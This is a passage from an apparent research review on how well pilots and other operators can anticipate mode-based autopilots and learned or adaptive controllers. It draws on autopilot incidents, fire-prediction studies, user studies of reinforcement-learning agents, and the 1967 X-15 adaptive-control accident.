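The autopilot did give visible feedback, because it turned the pilots' own control wheels. Norman described a second flight, from a pilot's 1987 report, in which an autopilot silently compensated for a large fuel leak. The captain noticed the turned wheel only after the flight engineer pointed out an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal rerun of that flight in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer there also missed the turned wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. One informal run proves little, but it suggests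 that knowing about a limit doesn't make people notice when the aircraft is approaching it.

Norman thought it would be easy to program a warning for any particular case, such as a wheel that keeps turning, but hard to cover unforeseen problems without overwhelming the crew with alarms.

A learned policy could make this masking worse. If it could use the rudder, it might have kept the 747 level for longer and given the crew more time. But the better a policy compensates for a fault, the less the fault shows in the flight path. An observer of the *MAVEN* drone would have seen safe, fast flight at every level of thrust loss tested, with little to suggest how much more loss the drone could handle.

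### Is a written limit easier to anticipate?

People can look up a written limit. "The autopilot can't use the rudder" is a single consistent rule, the kind that the workers in Bansal's study learned best, and an instructor can teach it before an accident happens. The 747 training manual already told pilots that, after an engine failure, they should trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred before disconnecting the autopilot.

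But a written number often limits something other than what the pilot wants to know. The conventional controller tested by Al Tasim and Sun never tilts the drone more than 35 degrees. To hold its position in a steady wind v, the drone has to lean into it until

½·ρ·A·v² = m·g·tan θ

where ρ is the density of the air, A is the drone's effective drag area, m is its mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and θ is the tilt. With the simulated drone's values, a tilt of 35 degrees balances a wind of about 28 m/s. Yet the controller was already metres off course in tests where the average wind was at most 20 m/s. Gusts and the drone's own speed add to the wind it feels, and the controller responds only after the wind has pushed it away from its path. Someone who knew the written limit and did the calculation correctly would have trusted the controller for too long.

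Learned policies also have limits that can be written as numbers, since their designers choose the training range. A manual could state that a policy had trained with up to 50% thrust loss, and a cautious pilot could treat that as the limit. This rule would be safe for the *MAVEN* drone, though it would exclude many conditions the drone can handle. A numerical limit would not have helped with Zanatta's drone, because the obstacles were in different places than in training, and that difference can't be measured on a scale.

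The larger difference is in what a display could show. A gauge on the 747 showing how much of its available control the autopilot was using would have read about 30% at 10:12:30 and 87% at 10:13:10, 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. A learned policy's commands also have limits, so the same gauge would show when the policy was nearing them, but not when it had left its training range. A policy flying a drone toward an obstacle in an unfamiliar place may give gentle commands, well within its limits, until the drone hits the obstacle.

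## What categories do operators invent for continuous behaviour, and do they help?

A pilot who can see neither a mode name nor the limits of the training range has to make sense of a learned policy from experience. People in this position tend to group what they have seen into a few named categories. These informal categories help them anticipate behaviour only if they can tell beforehand that a category applies. Drivers, for example, speak of "phantom braking" when a car with driving automation slows down for no reason they can see. The term is useful for discussing experiences and reporting faults, but it describes only an outcome, so drivers who know it still can't predict where the car will brake.

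### One curve learned as two lines

Psychologists call it knowledge partitioning when people learn a complicated relation as separate simple pieces and consult only one at a time. In an experiment that Lucas and colleagues review, Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002) taught people how a downhill wind affects the speed at which a fire spreads on a slope. Fires tend to climb, so in a light wind the fire moves uphill, and slightly more wind slows it. Beyond the point where wind and slope balance, the fire moves downhill, and more wind speeds it up. A graph of how fast the fire spreads against wind speed is therefore U-shaped.

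Each example was labelled either a "back-burn", which is a fire that firefighters light in the path of the main fire to starve it of fuel, or a fire "to be controlled". The same curve held for both, so the label added nothing for anyone who knew the wind speed. However, most of the light-wind examples were labelled "back-burn" and most of the strong-wind examples "to be controlled".

When the researchers later tested new combinations, people let the label decide. Given a back-burn in a strong wind, they extended the falling half of the curve, much as a comparison group did that had learned only that half. Their knowledge of the other half made no difference. (Lucas and colleagues call the participants firefighters, but they were novices.)

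Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke built a general theory on such results in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004). In simplified form, the learner holds several straight-line rules, and the situation determines which rule, k, supplies the answer:

y = a_k·x + b_k

This has the same form as the mode logic u = f_m(x), so the learner has invented modes for a relation that has none.

The theory predicts that when people answer the same question many times, their answers will cluster around two or more values rather than one. Three experiments supported this prediction. Participants responded as if the examples followed several overlapping straight lines, even without labels and even when a single curve would have explained every example. A pilot could therefore split a smooth policy into pieces without being given labels.

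The prediction also matters when testing pilots. If the right answer is a descent of 1,000 ft per minute, and a pilot says 500 half the time and 1,500 the other half, the answers average to the right rate even though each one is off by 500 ft per minute.

Only some people split what they learn into pieces. In *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts*, Proulx, Hélie and colleagues (2007) used variations of the firefighting task and found that fewer people split their knowledge when the display contained irrelevant information. Some people also used curved pieces. With more training sessions, the straight-line pieces seemed to disappear, and the splitting that remained came from misjudging where the curve turned.

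Other experiments give an idea of how common the habit is. People sorted simple shapes into two groups, and the shapes' colour served as the label. Of 100 people who learned the task, 58 learned the true rule and ignored the colour, 14 split their knowledge completely, 17 did so partly, and 11 followed no recognisable strategy. Colour had no effect when the shapes were upright rectangles that people quickly learned to sort by height and width. It mattered again when the researchers tilted the rectangles and made the sorting rule harder.

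In *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003), participants who split their knowledge by context made no use in one context of what they had shown they knew in the other. Difficult tasks encourage this splitting, so pilots would be more likely to do it with a policy that responds to six interacting inputs than with one that responds mainly to height.

### The same fire, described twice

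The labels in these experiments came from *Knowledge partitioning* (Lewandowsky and Kirsner, 2000), a study in which experienced bush-fire commanders predicted how fires would spread. The commanders were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope pushed a fire in opposite directions.

A second experiment, reported in *Competing Strategies in Categorization* (Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths, 2000), showed that the commanders relied on how a fire was described. When a fire was presented as one to bring under control, they uniformly expected it to run downhill with the wind, but when a physically identical fire was presented as a back-burn, they expected it to climb the slope into the wind. One of the two predictions had to be wrong. Novices' predictions did not depend on the description in this way, so the commanders had probably acquired the habit on the job.

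A commander who went by the label would usually be right, without having to weigh the slope against the wind. Most back-burns do climb, because firefighters rarely light them in strong winds and choose places where the fire is likely to advance towards the main fire. Most fires that need controlling are driven by wind.

The label fails in the cases that call for that comparison, such as a dangerous fire on a steep slope in a light wind. The commanders made this error despite having more than 15 years' experience and training that emphasised the physics of fire. An expert who is right nearly every time has little reason to suspect a mistake.

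Pilots could make the same mistake with a learned policy, particularly if they brought categories from an older aircraft. The MD-11's computer sped the aircraft up in a late descent but held its speed when the planned path had been too steep. A memoryless policy that received only the height error and current speed would give the same command whenever those readings were the same, whatever had put the aircraft above its path. An MD-11 pilot who still used the categories "late descent" and "descent overspeed" would expect two different responses, just as the commanders expected two different fires.

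### What pilots make of the modes they already have

Airline pilots form informal categories even when the automation has official ones. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). Hutchins, Holder and Hayward write in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* that the diagrams of the underlying logic run to dozens of pages and are probably too complex for even the engineers who created them to understand easily. They conclude that pilots "should and do apparently develop and use simplified models", much as air traffic controllers may treat a stream of aircraft on one route as a single flow.

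To see how such models develop, Hutchins (2007), in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, followed pilots through their first 18 months on the Airbus A320. He interviewed 15 pilots in the first days of training, 14 after a few months of airline flying, 13 after about a year and seven after about 18 months. Researchers also rode in the cockpit for about half the interviews. He then counted how often the pilots used 22 automation-related terms and which terms occurred together.

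The pilots first mastered the "selected" modes, in which they set the targets themselves. They took longer to learn the "managed" modes, in which the flight management computer sets the targets. After 18 months, their understanding of managed descent was still changing. These conclusions rest partly on how much the pilots talked about each subject, which is a loose measure of understanding. Only seven pilots were left at the end.

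Hutchins found that the pilots used a small set of simple models. According to *Training Managed Descent Modes*, which analyses the same kind of interviews, these included basic rules that any instrument-rated pilot knows, such as using pitch to control speed. The airline's training materials didn't present these rules, which the pilots had brought from earlier flying.

A borrowed model can fail, as one interview shows. A pilot in a managed descent wanted to get down sooner, so he raised the speed target. In many aircraft and modes, that lowers the nose and steepens the descent. Here the engines sped up and the rate of descent stayed the same, and the pilot wondered "why is it doing that?" The autopilot was probably using pitch to hold a computed path, so the extra speed had to come from thrust. The pilot had applied a rule from one kind of descent to another that looked much the same.

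The pilots also developed more practical categories. UC San Diego's *After 18 months in service*, a summary of the findings, reports that they knew when to expect the automation to work well and when to expect problems, but still lacked a clear and complete model of it. They were also learning to arrange their flying to avoid surprises. A pilot can use a rule like "don't rely on it after a late change of altitude" without knowing why it is true. Such rules would suit a learned policy, because its inner workings offer little to understand. The interviews didn't test how accurate the pilots' rules were.

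### Categories learned from other pilots

Pilots start forming expectations of a new aircraft before they fly it. In *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, pilots who had not yet flown the A320 described its automation in similar terms whether or not they had flown automated aircraft before. They commonly thought that the aircraft does everything, leaving the pilot only to watch, so flying skills fade. Another common view was that many modes are hard to tell apart and so cause surprises.

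The researchers used these shared ideas to predict how pilots at a different airline would answer a survey. For each of ten statements about automation, they predicted whether pilots would mostly agree on one answer or split into two groups, and they were right about nine. The same team had already collected and studied the survey answers, which weakens the test. The result still suggests that much of what pilots say about automation comes from other pilots.

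UC San Diego describes pilots as a community that generates and maintains its own knowledge of a new aircraft. Pilots would probably name a learned policy's recurring behaviours within months. A new pilot told that the aircraft "likes to come in high" could then know what to look for on the first flight, but might also stop looking for anything else.

Pilots who share a vocabulary don't necessarily share categories, however. Hutchins's team asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots to judge how similar the names of the vertical modes were. UC San Diego's *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft* reports that the pilots fell into three groups. Some sorted the modes by what they do, such as whether pitch controls speed or holds a path. Others sorted them by when pilots use them, separating those for climbing from those for descent and approach.

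These pilots flew the same aircraft for the same airline, saw the same mode names on the same display, and could look up what a mode did if they disagreed. Pilots who disagreed about an invented category would have no manual to consult, and might not discover the disagreement. If one said that the aircraft was "coming back to the path", expecting only a steeper descent, the other might expect it to speed up.

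### When a category is worth having

The main benefit of categories is that they leave less to learn. Suppose a pilot sorts flying into four kinds and only two of a policy's six inputs matter in each. With ten values per input, the million cases needed to cover every combination fall to

4 × 10² = 400 cases

The saving is real only if the four kinds match the policy's behaviour and the pilot can tell which kind applies.

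A rough calculation shows how often the pilot can afford to choose the wrong kind. The figures are illustrative. Let a pilot without categories misjudge the descent rate by 250 ft per minute. With categories, the pilot is wrong by 75 ft per minute when the category fits and by 1,500 when it doesn't. If q is the share of occasions on which it doesn't fit, the average error with categories is

75·(1 − q) + 1,500·q

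This is below 250 when q is less than about 12%. But large errors should count for more in flying, and if we compare root mean square errors, which give them more weight, the categories help only when q is below about 2.5%.

A category can therefore be right 95% of the time, feel dependable and still do more harm than good. The labels students learned in one of the fire experiments were right for 75% of the fires. A pilot's category that was right 75% of the time would raise the average error to about 430 ft per minute, which is higher than with no categories.

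The interviews show that pilots form informal categories, and the fire experiments show that categories can mislead experts badly. But none of these studies measured q for pilots, or compared the predictions of pilots who used informal categories with those of pilots who didn't, so we can still only infer how much the categories help.

### Confusion with nothing to check

A pilot who puts a continuous policy in the wrong informal category may experience an automation surprise but not mode confusion, because the policy has no actual modes. This difference may not matter much to the pilot, though. Believing that a learned policy "always levels off from here" is like the MD-88 captain's belief that altitude capture would end the climb.

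The captain could at least check the belief against the annunciator, where the field was blank. Operators who invent an informal category have no such display, so they can check it only against the aircraft's behaviour.

This loss is smaller if pilots don't look at the annunciator anyway. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed 562 pilots and asked whether they always checked it to see which mode was active. Several admitted they did not and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Hutchins and colleagues suspected that others had said yes because it was the approved answer.

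Smooth behaviour can also make a badly placed boundary less harmful. In the descent at 1,500 ft per minute, a level-off at 0.05 g begins about 194 ft above the selected altitude. Suppose the pilot thinks that "levelling off" starts at 300 ft and that the descent rate then falls by 5 ft per minute for each foot of height lost. The error in the pilot's expected descent rate grows from zero at 300 ft to a maximum of about 580 ft per minute at 116 ft, then shrinks to zero at the selected altitude. The aircraft seems to level off late, but it does level off, unlike the MD-88.

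A wrong category does far more harm near a switching boundary. If the pilot has learned that the policy "goes over the top" of oncoming traffic, and the aircraft is a few feet on the other side of the boundary, the pilot expects a climb at 1,500 ft per minute and gets a descent at the same rate, a sudden error of 3,000 ft per minute. Informal categories therefore do the least harm where the policy changes gradually, but pilots also need them least there.

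### When the policy is retrained

A software update can make an accurate category wrong. An engineer can change one rule in mode logic and list the change in a bulletin. Retraining a network adjusts many weights together, so its behaviour can change in situations where nobody intended it to, and there are no mode names to describe the difference.

An update can hurt even if it makes the policy better. In the assembly-line game by Bansal's team, accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Imagine that the AI is wrong about one particular fifth of the objects, and that a worker has learned to recognise them. The worker accepts the other 80% and earns an average of

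0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents

An update then halves the errors to 10%, but on different objects. The worker still computes the old fifth and accepts everything else, including all of the new errors:

0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 1.2 cents

Although the AI has improved, the worker's earnings have fallen by more than half. Earnings rise to 3.6 cents once the worker learns the new pattern, so the cost of the update depends on how long the learning takes.

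Experiments suggest that changing people's minds can take a long time. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths had 60 students learn to predict whether a fire would follow the wind or the slope. The students saw the wind speed, the gradient and a label. Going by the label alone gave the right answer for 12 of the 16 training fires. A simple diagram showed the true relation between wind and slope. One group had the diagram from the start, another received it halfway through, and a third never saw it.

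The table gives the share of correct predictions for fires that broke the label rule. "New" fires appeared only in the tests, while "familiar" ones had also appeared in training.

| When students saw the diagram | New fires, halfway | New fires, at the end | Familiar fires, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | 28% | 84% |
| From halfway | 15% | 28% | 80% |
| From the start | 45% | 38% | 94% |

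The explanatory diagram helped only the students who received it before they had learned the shortcut. Those who received it halfway did no better on new fires at the end than those who never saw it. Even students who had it from the start seemed to drift towards the shortcut with practice. In a second experiment, Lewandowsky and colleagues replaced the fixed diagram with a display that showed the combined effect of wind and slope for each fire, but students who had learned the shortcut kept using it.

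Each test contained only two new fires of this kind, so the percentages are imprecise. The researchers also left the exceptions out of the opening rounds, which made the shortcut look perfect at first. A pilot's first months might similarly include many routine flights before an unusual one.

The last column shows how testing can miss a shortcut. By the end, the students had memorised the familiar exceptions and got most of them right, but they still failed on new ones. A simulator check that reused last year's scenarios could pass a pilot whose categories were wrong.

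This experiment only partly resembles a software update, because the explanation changed but the fires did not. After an update, the old category would start to fail, and the failures might prompt a pilot to revise it. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a closer case. In an experiment by Edgell and Morrissey (1987), a single cue predicted the outcome at first. When a combination of two cues became predictive, people kept relying on the single cue. Lewandowsky and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the task became easier partway through, but people improved no faster than before.

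People can also change quickly. A man who had trained for 500 sessions in mental multiplication became considerably faster almost as soon as he learned a more efficient method. However, he had explicit instructions for doing the whole task. Airlines could come closest to that by teaching an updated policy as a new controller, before pilots had flown it and adapted their old categories. Pictures may help at that stage. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997) found in *Expertise in the management of bushfires* that visual aids during training helped people form a more integrated model of how fires behave.

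Engineers could also replay recorded flights through the old and new policies to find the situations where their commands differ most. This would give instructors examples to teach, including cases that contradict the names pilots already use. The comparison would miss differences that arise only in conditions absent from the recordings, so a change in behaviour during severe icing could go unnoticed until a crew encountered it.

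## How well do people predict learned and adaptive controllers in tests and in flight?

No published study appears to have asked the same pilots to predict the behavior of both a mode-based autopilot and a continuous learned policy on the same flight, which would be the most direct way to settle the dispute. The MD-11 experiment used only one autopilot and varied its labels. The nearest evidence comes from people who predicted the behavior of learned agents in games and simulations, and from pilots who flew a research aircraft whose controller kept adjusting itself and had no named modes.

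In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched an agent for 20 steps and then predicted its next five actions. The agent followed a hand-written script with a finite number of states, so it worked much like an autopilot that has modes but doesn't display them. Repeating the test with the state names displayed, and again with a learned policy doing the same task, would come close to the missing comparison between mode-based and learned controllers.

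### Guessing a learned agent's next target

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2020) tested how well 124 people with no training in AI could predict a learned agent's actions in a simple war game. The agent controlled a tank and, at each of 14 decisions, had to attack one of up to four surrounding objects, such as forts, cities and other tanks. Participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, gave their reasons, and then saw what it did.

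Neural networks estimated how many points each attack would eventually bring in each of six categories, such as damage to enemy forts. The agent chose the attack with the highest total, so its choice could switch wherever the top two totals were nearly equal. It therefore had neither a continuous policy nor named modes.

After each decision, one group saw only the agent's action and its result. A second group also saw heat maps of the objects that most affected the estimates. A third saw bars showing the points expected in each category, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

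Accuracy depended far more on the situation than on the explanation.

| Situation | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Only one enemy on the map (decision 5) | Nearly everyone was right |
| Decisions 2, 3 and 13 | At least 75% of the group without explanations were right |
| An enemy tank threatened a friendly city, and the agent attacked a different enemy (decision 4) | More than three-quarters were wrong |
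| The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies (decisions 10 and 12) | No group did better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time |

In decision 4, many participants expected the agent to protect its ally, as a person probably would, but it attacked enemy tanks only when there was no other enemy. This may be because none of its six reward categories covered damage to a tank. A pilot could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that a learned policy reflects the pilot's own priorities when its training reward left one out.

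People seem to think about learned agents in terms of goals. For *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues showed 43 people videos of two agents at different stages of training and collected 832 statements about them. The statements fell into four themes: what the agent was trying to achieve, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. The study did not test predictions, and its questionnaire may have encouraged some of these themes. An observer who thinks in terms of goals will predict well only when the goal they have in mind matches the one training produced.

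Anderson's team found no sign that any group improved over the 14 decisions, even though participants saw the right answer each time and had at least eight minutes per decision. Experience with similar games was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.05). Pilots make far more than 14 decisions in their first year on an aircraft, so the result is weak evidence of what long practice might achieve.

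Participants who saw both explanations described the agent's overall strategy significantly better than those who saw none. Yet at decisions 6, 9 and 11 they made the least accurate predictions of any group, and participants without explanations made the most accurate. At decision 6, one participant without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, which side each object was on and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly. This suggests that an explanation can help people understand a controller's strategy without helping them predict its next action.

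The bars did help with the enemy tanks, because they showed that the agent expected more points from other targets. But the bars also drew attention away from the game. People who saw only the bars mentioned the current situation in 9.1 of their 14 explanations on average, compared with 11.6 for people who saw neither bars nor maps. Many tried to predict the bars first and worked out the action from them. A cockpit display of a learned policy's reasons might leave a pilot with less time to watch the aircraft.

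### Will it land safely?

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to flying, in which a player fires a spacecraft's main and side engines to land it between two flags on the moon. The researchers trained a neural network to play and adjusted the game so that the network and a human player succeeded about equally often.

The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of each recorded landing and predicted whether it would succeed. The network flew half of the landings in the test, and the human flew the other half. Participants could earn money for correct predictions but received no feedback between landings, unlike the workers who learned an AI's error boundary in the assembly-line game.

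The table shows the results for participants who knew who was flying. It converts their accuracy on successful landings into false alarms.

| Who was flying | Failed landings correctly predicted | Successful landings wrongly expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54% | 38% |
| Human | 66% | 30% |

If a supervisor took control whenever they expected a crash, then with the network flying they would step in on 54% of the landings that were going to fail and 38% of those that were going to succeed, a difference of 16 percentage points. The difference would be 36 points with the human flying.

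Participants who did not know who was flying were also less accurate with the network, by 7 points on successful landings and 9 on failures, so being told that a machine was flying doesn't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to flying style. Human players tended to steady the spacecraft above the landing pad and then descend, whereas the network tended to fly outside the flags first and then slide along the ground to the middle. A participant who had just learned to land like a human would have trouble telling a good slide from a bad one.

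Participants did not notice this, and estimated that they had made about as many correct predictions for the network as for the human. This is another reason to measure pilots' predictions instead of relying on their opinions.

These results suggest that a policy is easier to supervise when it flies the way its supervisor would. The airline pilots who best explained why an aircraft overshot a radio beam also drew on their own flying. A designer could reward a learned policy for following familiar flight paths, though this might rule out some efficient ones. The results do not show that the network would be harder to predict than an autopilot, because the comparison was with a person.

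### What newer studies measure

More recent user studies mostly test explanations, and few measure whether a person can predict a controller unaided. In *xSRL* (2024), groups of 30 watched videos of a learned agent navigating under safety constraints, then answered questions such as what it would probably do in a given kind of situation. Explanations of the agent's overall behaviour gave higher scores than explanations of single decisions on both reported measures (60% against 48%, and 74% against 69%). Explanations of overall behaviour also suit pilots, who have to predict what a controller will do in situations that no one has yet explained.

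*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which observers read an explanation of a simulated rescue worker's behaviour and chose its next move "according to the explanation". If the explanation is wrong, an observer can answer correctly and still be wrong about the agent. The study also copied the agents' behaviour into decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions. The trees matched between 83% and 100% of the agents' choices, depending on the agent and its task, so a pilot who learned the least accurate tree perfectly would mispredict about one choice in six.

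In other studies, people diagnosed behaviour they had already seen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people looked for the cause of an agent's failures, with or without explanations. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 people with some knowledge of computing searched for the event that triggered a change in a faulty agent's behaviour. Eight could query the agent's past behaviour, while the other five watched selected videos. Finding such a trigger is much like discovering an unlabelled mode, so this method could help instructors prepare to teach a new policy.

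Of these tests, the one in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) is the closest to steering a real vehicle and also the smallest. People saw a road image and some logical rules extracted from a driving network's neurons, then guessed which of two steering angles the network would choose. They were right more often when they considered the rules useful. This is encouraging, because participants in the lunar landing study could not tell when they were predicting well. The 2022 paper calls its test minimal and recommends a more rigorous one.

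### Making an agent keep to its plan

A designer can have a policy output its planned actions in advance and then follow them, instead of explaining the policy. *A Framework for Predictable Actor-Critic Control*, by Coad, Ault and colleagues, proposes a way to do this without letting the agent follow a bad plan for long.

The agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to imagine the next several steps. The commands it imagines become its plan. At each step, it compares the planned command with the one its policy would choose afresh. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of its future score if it gives command a in situation s. It keeps to the plan as long as

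Q(s, a_planned) + ε ≥ Q(s, a_new)

where ε is the largest loss the designer will accept at any one step. If the planned command fails this test, the agent makes a new plan from that point on.

The total loss also has a limit. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. If every step costs at most ε, the whole sequence costs at most

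ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

The experiments used γ = 0.98, so the limit was 50ε, which is a weak guarantee. If ε is 1% of the difference in score between a trained agent and one acting at random, the trained agent could lose half of that difference. At 2%, it could lose all of it and score no better than the random agent. The proof also assumes that the estimates Q are exact, which they never are in practice.

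The measured losses stayed within the limit on average and were often much smaller.

| Simulated task | Average steps planned ahead | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Landing on the moon | 12 | Little or none |
| Two-legged walker | 5 | Little or none |
| One-legged hopper | 4 | Little or none |
| Running robot | 3 | About 22% |
| Humanoid robot | 2 | About 22% |

These plans are far too short to help a pilot. The lunar lander simulation normally runs at 50 steps per second, so 12 steps cover about a quarter of a second. A plan that warned of a level-off 30 seconds ahead would need 1,500 steps. Coad and colleagues suspect that results were worse on the tasks with more inputs because those tasks were harder to model, which suggests that longer plans would be harder still.

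A flight policy could commit to a path instead of a list of future elevator positions, which pilots have little use for. It might announce "descending to 5,000 ft, levelling off from 5,200" and still change its elevator commands to stay on that path.

Either kind of plan is a hidden state unless a display shows it to the pilot. Even then, the pilot could be surprised when the agent abandons the plan, much as pilots are when an autopilot reverts to another mode, so the display would need to draw attention to the change.

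Some plans are also easier to predict than others, even when they aren't announced. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) describes robots that choose their actions so that an observer can work out the rest after seeing the first few. In one test, a robot visited five power sources while participants drove a second robot and adapted to it. The five sources can be visited in 120 different orders, 24 of which remain possible once the robot has reached the first. If the robot is following an obvious route, that route stands out among the 24, but the most efficient route might not. An earlier experiment had confirmed that planning this way makes a robot's later actions easier to predict.

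### Predicting from inside the controller

An agent that already makes plans may not need retraining to be predictable, if someone can read its plans. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared predicting an agent's actions from its plans with predicting them from the activity of its neurons. Neural networks, not people, made the predictions.

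The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets. A prediction counted as correct only if it got all of the next five moves right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through possible futures before each move, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor could see the sequence of moves that the search had explored most often. If errors on successive moves were independent, the predictor would have gotten each move right about 97% of the time instead of 83%.

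Neuron activity helped much less with two agents that did no explicit planning, and it did not help predict whether they would step on a particular blue square within five moves. The square had no effect on their scores, so they had probably not learned to represent it. A learned flight policy might likewise contain no usable information about something the pilot cares about, such as passenger comfort, if training never rewarded it.

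Chung and colleagues also ran an agent forward in a learned simulation and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading a plan, as long as the simulation was accurate. A designer could add essentially the same thing to a learned flight policy as a predicted-path display.

When the simulation was made worse, for instance by using a smaller network or adding random disturbances that it could not represent, predictions from running the agent forward generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans. A simulated policy can encounter situations that never occurred in training and then behave differently from the real one. An explicit plan predicts better because, even if it is based on a poor forecast, the agent is using it to choose its actions. For a pilot in unexpected wind, a display of the controller's own plan might therefore be more reliable than a separate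 simulation.

These results show that the information exists, but not that people could use it. A pilot reading a plan faces different limits from a program trained on 50,000 examples, especially if the display is as demanding as the one in Anderson's experiment. The puzzle also allowed only a few moves at each step.

### An aircraft that adjusted its own controls

Pilots flew with a controller that changed without named modes long before learned policies existed. The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that flew above 350,000 ft, where the air is too thin for the tail surfaces to work. Their effect increases rapidly as the aircraft descends, so a controller setting that suits one part of the flight can be quite wrong for another.

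One of the three X-15s had an adaptive system, which changed its own settings in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers its 65 flights. When the pilot moved the stick, the system treated this as a request for a certain rate of rotation. In simplified form, it then moved the tail surfaces by

u = K·(r_requested − r)

where r is the actual rate of rotation and K, called the gain, sets how strongly the system reacts to a difference. The system raised K until the controls began a small, rapid oscillation, then tried to hold it at that point. If the tail surfaces lost half of their effect, K would roughly double, and the aircraft would respond to the stick about as before.

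K could take any value within a range, and no mode change marked its movements. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all affected it, so its value depended partly on the last few seconds of flight. In this respect it resembled the memory of a recurrent network, although engineers had written the rule and understood what K meant. (The system also had conventional hold modes, which the pilot selected.)

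Pilots rated how well the aircraft handled in each phase of flight. They rated the adaptive aircraft about the same as the other two X-15s, whose gains did not adapt, except in thin air, where they rated it clearly better. In a simulator, the engineers made the basic aircraft too unstable to fly unaided, and pilots still found it acceptable with the adaptive system on.

K was often far from its intended value, but pilots usually could not tell. This seldom mattered, Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, because a pilot decides what the aircraft should do, moves the stick, and moves it further if the response is too weak. The pilot never has to predict the position of the tail surfaces. In the NASA report, an X-15 pilot praised the system because it "unburdened the pilot", leaving time to check the instruments and even for "sightseeing".

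### What the pilots stopped feeling

The steadier response also removed signs that pilots had relied on. In most aircraft, lowering the landing gear makes the nose pitch slightly, which confirms that the gear has moved. The adaptive X-15 cancelled this movement automatically. Its nose also stayed steady as the aircraft slowed, whereas a conventional aircraft's would drop.

According to Thompson, who flew the X-15, and Welsh, the aircraft felt "completely solid to the pilot right up to the point" at which he lost control. Pilots had to watch the airspeed or the angle of the wing to the airflow, because they could no longer feel a warning through the stick. On landing, they had to push the stick forward when they would normally pull it back, so they set a slight nose-down rotation beforehand that let them pull as usual.

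Both reports attribute most of these effects to the stick commanding a rate of rotation, not to the changing gain. A fixed-gain or learned controller could have the same effects. The lost signs are therefore evidence about any controller that compensates very well, such as the 747 autopilot that kept the wings level until it ran out of control authority.

The X-15's adaptive system could compensate for equipment failures so well that pilots did not notice them. In 65 flights, it had ten electronic failures that lasted long enough for someone to find them. Pilots noticed one, which felt like a slight directional imbalance. Maintenance technicians discovered eight others that had not affected performance in flight. The designers had intended this, since a working channel could raise its gain to make up for a failed one.

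Thompson and Welsh write that pilots new to the system tended to distrust it and sometimes felt that it was flying the aircraft instead of them. They came to appreciate it as they gained experience, though some distrusted it again after something went badly. All of them worried about how much control it had, because a malfunction could be disastrous.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

On 15 November 1967, the X-15 with an adaptive flight control system broke up during its return from high altitude, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal accident up to that time involving an aerospace vehicle with such a system.

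About a minute after launch, an electrical disturbance began, probably in an experiment carried in a wing pod. It repeatedly drove the adaptive gains below their proper values and slowed their recovery. A NASA timeline covers the later events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small steering rockets |
| 10:33:25 | The flight controller says he is slightly high but in "real good shape" |
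| 10:33:39 | Adams says the controls seem "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin after three turns and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive system begins a self-sustaining oscillation |

The oscillation was a known weakness. If the gain was too high for the surrounding air, the system could command the tail surfaces to move faster than they were able to. The surfaces then lagged, and each late correction caused another. Large signals could also hide the small oscillation that the system used to adjust its gain, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

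The X-15 had a further problem because it used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll. When pitch commands used up all of the surfaces' movement, none was left to control roll. This briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights. NASA's 1971 report describes one case that began with "a rather modest pitch control command" and some roll. With a lower gain, the same stick movement might have been harmless, so a pilot could not have predicted the result from stick movement, attitude and speed alone.

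In the accident, the oscillation left the aircraft without effective damping, and the aircraft's motions continued until the forces broke it apart. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the system's abnormal behaviour in a detailed simulation, so the failure followed from the design, not a random fault.

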